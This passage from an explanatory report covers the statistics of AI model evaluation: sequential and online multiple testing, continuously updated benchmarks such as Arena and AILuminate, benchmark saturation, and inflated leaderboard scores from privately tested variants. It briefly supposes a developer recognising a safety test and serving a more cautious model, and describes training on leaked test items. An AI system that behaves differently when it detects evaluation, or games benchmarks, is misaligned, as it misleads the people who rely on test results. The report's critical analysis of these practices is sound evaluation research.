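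They also applied it to the recorded answers of 395 real models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The method needed only 6.2% of the full evaluation to determine whether each model belonged in the top three, because most models were clearly not contenders and their tests could stop early. Evaluators have to ask the questions in random order, because a benchmark sorted by subject could make a model look good until it reached its weak subjects.

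In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) used Pocock's method on 206 models that work with images and text. Stopping as soon as a model's score was accurate to within 2.5 points cut the cost of testing by 80%. The number of looks must be set in advance, which a team can do in its preregistration. They did not correct for comparing many models, and 206 models make 21,115 possible pairs. If a tenth of those pairs were truly tied, about 100 of them would show a significant difference at the 5% level.

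Other work extends the anytime-valid approach. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors decide which groups of cases to test, and how to sample them, as they search for failures. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks robot control programs and moves the permitted error between comparisons as results come in.

### When every update tests a new model

All these methods assume that the quantity they estimate stays fixed while the data accumulate. This is reasonable for one snapshot in one configuration, but not if a silent update changes the model halfway through.

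To reach a verdict on each new model, a team needs a separate test for each, so the number of tests keeps growing. Multiplying e-values from 20 different models would test the hypothesis that none of them meets a standard. Rejecting that hypothesis would show that at least one model does, but not which. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) distinguishes testing a growing number of hypotheses from testing one hypothesis repeatedly. The two problems can occur together, in which case a team can use an anytime-valid test for each model and a second correction across models.

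Suppose a team considers a chatbot safe if it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 5% of emergencies. The team tests 20 successive models, each with fresh questions, and assumes each model is unsafe until the data show otherwise. If every model has a true rate of exactly 5%, none should pass. But at the usual 0.05 significance level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. This formula assumes independent tests, so it applies here but not to repeated looks at the same data.

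If the team knew there would be exactly 20 models, it could test each at 0.25%. It doesn't know this, but it could split the 5% into an endless series of shrinking shares. For example, it could give the first model half of the budget, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and model *k* a share of 1/(*k*(*k*+1)). These shares add up to one. This is alpha-spending again, but across models instead of looks. It keeps the chance of even one false pass below 5%, but the twentieth model gets a significance level of only 0.012%.

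Online control of false discoveries is less strict. The false discovery rate is the average share of discoveries that are false, which in this case means the share of passes that go to models that don't meet the standard. If a team has already passed several models on strong evidence, it can accept slightly more risk on the next while keeping that share low. A method called LORD++ therefore starts with a small budget and adds to it after each pass. With a 5% target and half of the budget available at the start, the significance level for model *t* is

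$$\alpha_t = 0.025\,\gamma_t + 0.025\,\gamma_{t-\tau_1} + 0.05\sum_{j \ge 2}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$$

Here τ₁ is the position of the first model to pass, τ₂ the position of the second, and so on. The formula counts only passes before model *t*. The first pass adds 0.025 and each later pass adds 0.05, and the method spreads these amounts over the following models in the same shrinking shares.

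Suppose six of the 20 models have p-values below 0.05. An uncorrected test would pass all six. The table shows what the two corrections do.

| Model | p-value | Alpha-spending level | LORD++ level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0042 (pass) | 0.0021 (pass) |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.0012 (fail) | 0.0027 (pass) |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.0006 (fail) | 0.0050 (fail) |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 (fail) | 0.0016 (pass) |
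| 16 | 0.03 | 0.0002 (fail) | 0.0032 (fail) |
| 20 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 (fail) | 0.0011 (pass) |

Model 3 passes under LORD++ because its p-value is below 0.025/12, or 0.0021. That pass raises the significance level for model 4 from 0.0013 to 0.0138. The level falls to 0.0027 by model 6, but model 6 still passes. Under alpha-spending, a pass does not raise later levels, so only model 3 passes.

The corrections also increase the amount of testing each model needs. If model 20 never gave dangerous advice, it would need 59 questions to pass an uncorrected test, 134 under LORD++ and 177 under alpha-spending.

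The choice of correction depends on how much harm a mistake could do. LORD++ limits the average share of false passes over many models, which may suit a public list of chatbots that seem good enough to try. It doesn't limit the chance of at least one false pass to 5%. If a single unsafe model could do serious damage, the stricter method is worth the extra questions.

LORD++ also guarantees control of the false discovery rate only if the tests are independent. Results for successive models can share errors when the same AI grader marks their answers to the same questions. Robertson and colleagues describe a similar problem in trials that compare several drugs with one control group. Fresh questions for each model help, though a biased grader would still affect all the results. Alpha-spending doesn't need independence, which is another reason to use it for high-stakes decisions.

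A developer could also abuse the earning rule by submitting several harmless models that are certain to pass, to get an easier test for a doubtful one. Setting the rule in advance for which models enter the series would prevent this. The team also has to count every model it tests, including private variants it never reports.

One team can keep such a count for its own living evaluation, but the field has no shared error budget. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) warns that researchers who test hypotheses without central control and ignore earlier discoveries produce a constant stream of false discoveries. Twenty laboratories that each test one new model at the 5% level together have the same 64% risk of at least one false pass as one team that tests all 20, but no single laboratory would see a reason to correct for it.

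## How continuously updated benchmarks work

A single organisation can avoid some of the problems of uncoordinated testing by giving every new model the same test under the same rules. The test is usually a benchmark, which is a set of tasks plus a rule for scoring the answers. Many researchers publish a benchmark once and move on. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, lists an excessive focus on one-time testing among the complaints it collected from about 110 critical papers. There are four main ways to keep a benchmark running for years. A team can rerun a fixed test, replace the questions with newer ones, rotate questions from a private bank, or let users vote between anonymous models.

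### Rerunning a fixed test

Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub uses the simplest design. Epoch AI picks a benchmark, such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, and gives the same questions to old and new models, often testing a new model on the day it comes out. According to *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), Epoch AI stores the prompt, answer and score for every question as well as the average score. It also records which version of its code produced each result and links the result to the model's developer and release date, so readers get a dated series of scores on one test.

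When two models answer the same questions, the newer one's higher score can't come from easier questions, but it may partly reflect memory if the questions leaked into its training data. Epoch AI makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA before they can read its stored answers. This keeps automated crawlers from copying the answers, but it protects only the copy on Epoch AI's own site. Epoch AI also keeps nearly all the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, private. However, Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, notes that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

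A test meant to stay fixed can also change. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. The number of private problems fell from 338 to 326, so scores from May and July are not strictly comparable unless Epoch AI retested the older model.

### Replacing the questions

LiveBench reduces contamination by basing its questions on recent material, such as news articles and research papers. A model can't have memorised an article that appeared after its training ended. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) says that the questions change weekly, while *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) says monthly. The newest questions stay private, and older ones are published so that outsiders can check them. LiveCodeBench applies the same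 idea to programming.

A question is new only in relation to a particular model. A model whose training data ends in January can't have seen an article published in March, but a model trained on data up to June may have. A fair comparison therefore needs questions newer than both models' training data, and there may not be many of these for the latest models. Sculley and colleagues add that anything already online is a possible leak, however recent.

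The Konwinski Prize, a live test of software repair, closes this gap by freezing the models before the test problems exist. Teams submit their models, and the organisers wait three months while people report new problems in real software projects. The models then try to fix those problems. Because of the delay, each result describes a model that is at least three months old. The organisers also need a copy of the model to freeze, which is easier to get for open-weight models than for commercial products.

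In some fields, models can be tested on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In the CAFA 5 competition, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet worked out, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. Leaks are very unlikely in such a test, but few fields produce a steady supply of new answers. Renewing questions also costs more than rerunning old ones, and the difficulty of the test may change each time.

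### Rotating a private question bank

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit with members from industry and academia. Version 1.0 has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, along with reserve sets that developers haven't seen. MLCommons sends the prompts to a model, and specialised language models judge whether the responses are safe. Many of the prompts ask for harmful things and would trigger a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons arranges special access.

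MLCommons is building a system that decides when to replace prompts based on statistics for each prompt, not on dates. For example, if every recent model responds safely to a prompt, that prompt no longer helps to tell models apart and can be retired. After each change, the system checks whether the remaining prompts still cover all 12 hazards and a range of difficulty, and it requests new ones to fill any gaps. People review the cases that are hard for the judging models. MLCommons planned to build the first working parts during 2026, so it's too early to know how well the system works.

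Retiring easy prompts makes sense for ranking models, but it causes problems in a safety test. A later model might fail a retired prompt that all its predecessors passed, and nobody would find out. The remaining prompts are also harder on average, so an equally safe model could score lower the following year.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Wohnig and colleagues object that whoever runs a private benchmark controls access, updates and scoring. The origin of AILuminate's prompts is also unclear. MLCommons says that people wrote them, but *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists AILuminate among the benchmarks that intentionally used language models in producing their data. Nor are the prompts completely secret, because MLCommons has to send them to the companies whose models it tests. A company could keep them, or use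 the special access channel to recognise the test and serve a more cautious model.

### Voting between anonymous models

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, uses prompts from its visitors instead of a question bank. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for the better one and then learns which models they were. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard.

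Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single strength, *β*. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

*R* is the same strength on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, describes the strengths as coefficients from a logistic regression, which finds the values that best predict the votes.

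LMArena's *Arena-Rank* lists ratings calculated from a set of votes released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came tenth with 1,061, a gap of 63 points:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-63/400}} \approx \frac{1}{1.70} \approx 0.59$$

Leaving ties aside, voters would prefer the first-place model to the tenth-place model about 59% of the time. The second- and third-place models were 4.5 points apart, which gives the higher one a 50.7% chance of winning.

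Ratings based on few votes are imprecise. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the 95% confidence interval extends about 22 points on either side of the rating, which is more than the gap between second and fifth place on that list. Gemini 2.5 Pro had many more votes, and its interval extended only 6.5 points.

Arena can compare two models that have never been paired by using their results against the same other models. It can therefore show new and leading models to voters more often, and it reweights the votes so that this doesn't distort the ratings. It also retires older models from voting and publishes a list of the retired models.

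The main weakness is that votes measure what visitors like, which may be a confident, well-formatted wrong answer. Arena offers rankings that adjust for style, but this doesn't make voters better at spotting errors. Sculley and colleagues point out that a crowd can't judge work that needs specialist knowledge or takes days to verify. Wohnig and colleagues add the risk of spam and automated voting. A single rating per model also hides differences between tasks. If model A is better at programming and model B at poetry, an influx of programmers would raise A's rating even if neither model changed.

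### Comparing scores when the questions change

Suppose model A scores 60% on a benchmark in January and model B scores 75% in June, after the benchmark's maintainers have replaced most of the questions. Model B may be better, or the new questions may be easier, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

One solution is to keep some old questions as anchors. In this example, the team replaces the 400 questions that make up the published score. It also keeps 100 anchor questions that stay the same and don't count towards the score.

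| | Model A, January | Model B, June |
|---|---|---|
| 100 anchor questions | 60% | 66% |
| 400 other questions | 60% | 75% |

The team can use the anchors to estimate how much easier the new questions are, commonly with the Rasch model, which *Messier* (2026) applies to tests of AI agents. It is a simpler version of the formula behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, with the same slope for every question. In the Rasch model, a model's ability minus a question's difficulty equals the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Model B's log-odds are 0.66 on the anchors and 1.10 on the new questions, so if all the questions in each group are equally hard, the new ones are easier by 0.44. Adding this difference to Model A's log-odds of 0.41 on the anchors gives about 0.84 with unrounded figures, or a predicted score of 70% on the new questions. About ten points of the apparent 15-point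 improvement came from easier questions, and only five from a better model.

Even those five points are uncertain. With 100 anchors, the difference between 60% and 66% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the team couldn't be sure that model B was better. Reducing the margin to three points would take roughly 2,000 anchors, if the two scores are treated as independent.

Anchors also become less reliable with use, because each round of testing could leak them. Suppose some had entered model B's training data and raised its anchor score to 80%. The new questions would then look harder than the anchors, and the same calculation would predict a score of only 53% for model A. Model B would seem 22 points better instead of five. A team that uses anchors should therefore keep them private and watch for any that become easy much faster than similar questions.

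The alternative is to keep an anchor model. If the team can still run model A in June, it can give A the new questions and measure the change in difficulty directly. This works best with an open-weight model, since its developer can't withdraw it. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, uses an agent based on Kimi K2.7 only to set the zero point of its scale. Rerunning that agent on later tasks would connect them to the original scale, if the agent's software also stayed the same.

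Epoch AI's index links whole benchmarks in a similar way. *Messier* obtained a similar ordering of models from a different collection of agent benchmarks, but compared only the order because the two collections differ too much for their absolute values to match. All these methods assume that the old and new questions test much the same ability. If a team replaces algebra questions with geometry questions, no calculation can fully separate the effect of a harder test from the effect of a model being worse at geometry.

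### Whether results should be reproducible

Sculley and colleagues think AI researchers should stop relying on static tests. They propose treating any test as leaked once someone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet. By that rule, a published test can't stay trustworthy, so the field has to choose between results that others can reproduce exactly and results that leaks haven't distorted, and they prefer the latter. Researchers would repeat the same procedure with new tasks each time, ideally in competitions where many teams face the tasks at the same time and the organisers run every entry offline.

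The paper comes from current and former staff of Kaggle, the Google-owned company that hosts such competitions. They have an interest in the conclusion, but they have also seen how easily tests leak. In one Kaggle competition, on detecting signals from alien civilisations, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels, so competitors could find the answers from the files' timestamps.

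However, the paper also includes evidence that heavy reuse needn't ruin a benchmark's ranking. When other researchers tested image-recognition models on new pictures, the ranking closely matched the one from ImageNet, a public benchmark that the field had reused for years. This is only partly reassuring for language models, because they train on huge amounts of web text that may include the test itself.

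Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI analysis of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, which found tasks whose automatic checks rejected correct solutions. Anyone can look for such faults in a public test, but in a secret one they could lower scores unnoticed for years.

Fixed tests also help researchers check whether a provider has silently updated a model, since they can repeat the original questions and see whether the answers have changed. Changing tasks can't easily replace this use, because a lower score on new questions could simply mean that the questions are harder. The offline rule, applied strictly, would also exclude most commercial models unless their developers handed over copies.

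The disagreement is smaller for tests that combine public and private questions. FACTS Grounding publishes half of its questions, and a model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. As another compromise, LiveBench publishes its older questions. Outsiders cannot fully reproduce the latest score on either test, but they can check the test's quality.

### PeerBench's rolling exam

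Wohnig and colleagues try to build this compromise into PeerBench, a prototype platform. They model it on human exams, where candidates don't see the questions in advance but can study past exams.

A contributor writes a test and a program to score it, then submits a hash, a short code computed from both. The hash doesn't reveal the questions, but changing even one letter would produce a different hash, so the contributor can't alter the test undetected after seeing the results. The platform then runs the test on every registered model. At least three reviewers, who see only small random portions of the test, rate its quality from −1 to 2.

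The rating helps to determine how much the test counts towards a model's overall score:

$$w = \max\{0,\ 0.7 \times \text{quality} + 0.3 \times \min(2,\ \text{reputation}/100)\}$$

The maximum weight is 2. Each time a new test arrives, the platform retires a test with zero weight or, if there are none, the oldest test. It then publishes the retired test with all the answers, scores and reviews, and never uses it again. Anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the test is the original.

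The formula is flawed because a test that reviewers rate at zero still gets a weight of 0.6 if its author has a high enough reputation. Reviewers also earn reputation by agreeing with the consensus and can see one another's ratings, so they have a reason to copy them. Making the reviews blind would reduce the copying. Wohnig and colleagues describe the formula as open to change.

Timing is a harder problem. If PeerBench scores each model on request, developers get results at once. But a company's previous model may already have been tested on some of the same questions, which gives the company a chance to train its next model on them. Models scored at different times also get different tests. And an author who writes a test after a model's release can choose questions that favour or handicap it.

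Alternatively, developers can register for common test windows. At the end of each window, the platform gives all the registered models the same secret questions at the same time, then publishes the questions. This gives the fairest comparison within a group, but each window uses up a set of good questions, and comparing models from different windows requires some form of linking. A developer who misses one window also has to wait for the next.

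PeerBench is meant to use both immediate scoring and a common window, and its leaderboards would show which method produced each score. The prototype prioritizes immediate scoring, so a new model's first score is provisional until the platform has retired every test that was already in use when the model arrived. Common-window scores take longer but are better for choosing between two products, while immediate scores are more useful as an early warning that a new model has changed.

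### How long benchmarks stay useful

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so well that it can no longer separate them. Saturation can be good news, since it may mean that models have mastered the task. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), published in May, says that GPQA is clearly saturated. It also says that the usual kind of reasoning test, made up of text-only questions that have easily graded answers and that human experts can solve within hours, is obsolete. Constantin's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026) describes a similar problem with hacking tests. In October, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) described new benchmarks as being "created and solved with clockwork regularity".

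Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation across 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

*S* approaches 1 as the gap between the scores shrinks relative to the statistical noise. The team classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning that *S* was at least 0.7. The highly saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. The data predate the models of late 2026, so more of the 60 have probably saturated since.

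The count of 29 depends heavily on how the team calculated the noise. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, the team treated a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the top score on a 1,000-question test is 92% and the fifth is 88%. The team's method gives *S* = 0.75, so the test counts as highly saturated. The ordinary calculation, which uses all 1,000 questions, gives a gap of three standard errors and an *S* of almost zero. When the team used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

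Larger tests were less saturated. This is partly built into the formula, since the same two scores on a 10,000-question test would give *S* = 0.41. But the practical advice is still sound, because tests with more questions can detect smaller differences.

McGregor and colleagues built BenchRisk to score benchmarks on how well their makers have guarded against 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. They estimated the severity of each. One, with a severity of 0.8 out of 1, is that developers can run the test as often as they like. The AILuminate team restricts such runs, which McGregor and colleagues estimate cuts the likelihood of this problem from 1 to 0.3. The risk, which is severity times likelihood, therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and AILuminate earns the difference of 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, has no such restriction and earns no points for this risk.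 Each benchmark's total is converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

BenchRisk scored 26 benchmarks on longevity. AILuminate scored 75, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, scored 52. None of the others scored above 28, and 20 scored 11 or less, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam (11 each), GPQA (5), and six benchmarks that scored zero. Some of the people behind BenchRisk also worked on AILuminate, which is a reason for caution about its high score.

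These longevity scores measure precautions, not how long a benchmark lasts. GPQA scored only 5, yet Epoch AI credits it with "remarkable staying power". McGregor and colleagues compared the scores with the speed of progress on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on private ARC-AGI, but they say seven benchmarks are far too few to support a conclusion.

BenchRisk also scores benchmarks higher for keeping their tests private, while Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the finding is weak. It is also compatible with BenchRisk's scoring. Secrecy prevents memorisation, but a private test, of arithmetic for example, would still saturate as models got better at the task.

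A benchmark must leave room for higher scores if it is to stay useful as AI systems improve. *FrontierCS 2* measures how far an agent's solution exceeds a human reference solution, so scores can keep rising after an agent matches the human. Epoch AI has also built a benchmark from unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check, so there are no known answers to leak. Epoch AI warns that such benchmarks take more time and money to create. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that the makers of any benchmark decide in advance when they will revise or retire it, much as medical teams do with living reviews.

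### Who pays for upkeep

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a business that reported annualised revenue of $100 million in June 2026. Individuals use it for free, while AI developers and other companies pay for detailed analyses based on users' feedback. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Arena presents itself as a neutral third party, but some of its customers make the models it ranks. It has published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation but not all the votes behind it.

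The other designs depend on different sponsors. MLCommons uses its own staff, volunteers from member organisations and hired specialists. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath raises the same question about independence as Arena's sales to developers. LiveBench relies on one research team's willingness to continue maintaining it, which Wohnig and colleagues consider a weakness. For their own proposal, they suggest a neutral host such as MLCommons or the US standards agency NIST, with modest submission fees and public funding to help academic teams take part.

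A voting platform can close even if it is popular. Yupp, founded in 2024, attracted more than 1.3 million users and sold evaluations to some AI laboratories, but it couldn't find a workable business and announced its closure on 31 March 2026, as IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) reports. When the maintainers of a public question set stop work, anyone with a copy can continue testing new models. A voting platform is harder to replace, because its old votes don't cover new models and a successor would have to attract its own voters.

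## Selective reporting on live leaderboards

A live leaderboard can mislead readers even when its operator calculates every score correctly, because a developer can test several variants of a model in private and publish only the best score. This hidden selection inflates scores in much the same way as p-hacking, and outsiders can't correct for it without knowing how many variants the developer tried.

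### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%. On a test of 500 questions, chance gives each score a standard error of about two points, so the best of the 27 will score about 74% on average. If the developer publishes only that score, it will typically overstate the variant's accuracy by about four points.

The average inflation depends on three things:

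$$\text{inflation} = \sigma \, m_k \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here *σ* is the standard error of one score, and *m*ₖ is the average highest value among *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The correlation *ρ* measures how strongly chance moves the variants' scores together. Variants of one model often get the same questions right, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores. This shared luck doesn't help one variant beat another, so the more of it there is, the less the developer gains by choosing the highest-scoring one. The table gives the average inflation, measured in standard errors.

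| Variants tested | No correlation | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.63 |

The first few variants cause most of the inflation in the reported score. Testing 27 unrelated variants instead of three only a little more than doubles it.

On Arena, each variant collects its own votes, so the random errors in their ratings are mostly independent and the first column applies. A rating based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points. The best of three equally good variants would gain about 9 points by chance, the best of ten about 17, and the best of 27 about 22.

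### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how Arena treated different developers. They combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

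"The Leaderboard Illusion" looked for private variants by collecting about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had trained them. It attributed 27 variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. It found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that work with images. It found none from academic laboratories.

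Asking a model who made it isn't fully reliable. For example, several of the platform's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. But in its published reply, the platform's operator, then called LMArena, did not dispute the count of 27. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the developer then published one model, which took second place.

That model wasn't the one Meta released for people to download, so its ranking didn't apply to the public version of Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to add the downloadable version and tighten its rules.

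Nobody outside Meta and the platform knows how the other variants scored, so Singh and colleagues ran their own test. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the platform they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. A developer allowed to choose between the two results would have published the higher one.

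LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, and the two models were in fact identical. Given the width of the intervals, identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. The 17-point gap is therefore ordinary chance variation, which becomes a problem only when the developer can discard the lower score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

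### How much of the gain is luck

Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* called this gain a significant overstatement. The platform's own simulation, which started from real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

The two sides disagree less about the effect of luck than these figures suggest. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the formula above gives about 14 points. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 for the same case, using an approximation that overestimates the gain when there are few variants. Their 50-point figure is larger because the simulated variants differ in quality, so the developer is partly choosing a better model. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, the platform argues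 that the gain from choosing a better model is legitimate because a benchmark is supposed to help people find the best model.

Suppose 27 variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each receives 3,000 votes. On average, the winner's score will be about 42 points above the mean true rating. About 38 of those points come from the winner being truly better than the average variant, and only about four come from luck.

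LMArena is therefore right that most of the gain in such a case would be real, which matters to someone deciding whether to use the published model. But the gain is in how much Arena's visitors like the answers, and a variant chosen for that may be no better at anything else. Choosing the best-scoring variant also distorts comparisons between developers. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a developer whose models were weaker on average outranked a stronger rival because it could choose among several variants, while the rival had to submit one without seeing its score first.

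LMArena also argues, correctly, that the effect of luck shrinks as new visitors vote, but how fast it shrinks depends on whether the platform keeps the old votes in the calculation. If the winner of 27 identical variants has 3,000 votes, its rating is about 13 points too high on average. Adding 2,000 new votes to the old ones reduces the expected inflation to about eight points. Calculating the rating from the new votes alone reduces it to zero, but widens the confidence interval.

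### Unequal data and silent removals

Developers also receive data from the platform. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all test data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from many developers shared 29.7%. LMArena objected that an open-model share of 8.8% left out models such as Llama, and put the true figure at 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about definitions, because the paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%.

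Some models also appeared far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's sampled battles, compared with 3.3% for one from the startup Reka. These are each company's highest figures on any day, so companies with more models had more chances of a high one, but this effect is too small to explain a tenfold difference. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

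More battles give a developer more of the prompts that people use to judge models. To measure how much training on those prompts helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU didn't improve, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

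LMArena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an AI judge, not a measure of how people vote. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena rankings, but that correlation is across ordinary models and may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can improve a model's performance on similar prompts, but the size of the gain with human voters is unknown.

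The study found that 205 of the 243 public models had nearly stopped appearing, averaging ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although the platform's code listed only 47 as retired. Among proprietary models, 80% were inactive, compared with 88% to 89% of open ones.

Removing old models is normal, but it can distort the ratings when visitors' interests change. A model removed before an influx of programmers keeps a rating based on the earlier mix of questions. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. When they removed one model before the tasks changed, the ranking of the other three changed, because their earlier wins and losses against it still counted. The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but it doesn't measure how much Arena was affected, because the researchers chose the models' strengths.

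### How many hidden variants a lead could survive

Outsiders usually see only the published score, not how many variants the developer tested. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many variants a developer could have tested before its lead stopped being statistically significant.

The test statistic *z* is the lead over a rival divided by the lead's standard error. A single model's lead is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test if *z* is at least 1.64. If the developer chose the best of ten variants with independent chances of a lucky win, the threshold rises to 2.57, or to 2.90 for 27 variants. Correlation lowers these thresholds, to 2.08 for ten variants and 2.22 for 27 if the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.9 with one another and 0.5 with the rival's.

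The correlation among the hidden variants is also unknown, so the result is a curve showing, for each assumed correlation, the largest number of variants for which luck would not explain the lead. The assumed correlation must be no higher than that of the least similar pair, because one unusual variant among many near-copies still gives the developer an extra chance of a lucky score.

Yang and Chen applied this to the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. The top model's lead over the second had a *z* of 2.61.

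| Assumed minimum correlation | Variants the lead survives | After allowing for estimated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The last column allows for uncertainty in the standard error and in the winner's correlation with its rival, both estimated from the published results. On that stricter basis, the lead could survive 27 hidden variants only if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.849. The figure of 27 comes from Meta's tests on Arena and is only a reference point, since Yang and Chen have no evidence that the top model's developer tested that many.

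The correction must use the correlation between variants on the score that determines the ranking. Yang and Chen tested five variants of a small Qwen model on 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,319 mathematics problems from GSM8K. When they pooled all the questions, the typical correlation between variants was 0.90. But the ranked score gives the two tests equal weight, and GSM8K, which is shorter and much noisier, supplied 91% of the random variation in that score with only 9% of the questions. The variants also agreed much less on GSM8K, so the correlation for the ranked score was 0.46. Using the pooled figure would have made the correction far too small.

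The correlation of 0.46 assumes that a repeat of the test would use new questions from the same 57 MMLU subjects. If the subjects could also change, the correlation rises to 0.92, because the variants share strengths and weaknesses across subjects. An auditor therefore has to decide whether a claim is about those subjects or about knowledge in general before choosing a correlation.

For most of the leaderboard, the correction made no difference. Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that a model was better than the next-ranked model from another organisation. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to be significant even if the developer had tested only one model. The median *z* was 0.17. A lead of one place was therefore almost never good evidence that a model was better, though models far apart in the ranking may still differ clearly.

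Three leads passed the ordinary test. The third-ranked model's lead no longer passed after correction for as few as three hidden variants. The second-ranked model's lead, with a *z* of 3.26, still passed after correction for 27 variants, however correlated they were. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead with a *z* of 3.01 also passed under every correction.

### Tuning against the same test

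Yang and Chen's method assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any scores. Developers can also use each score to design the next variant, which can inflate results much faster.

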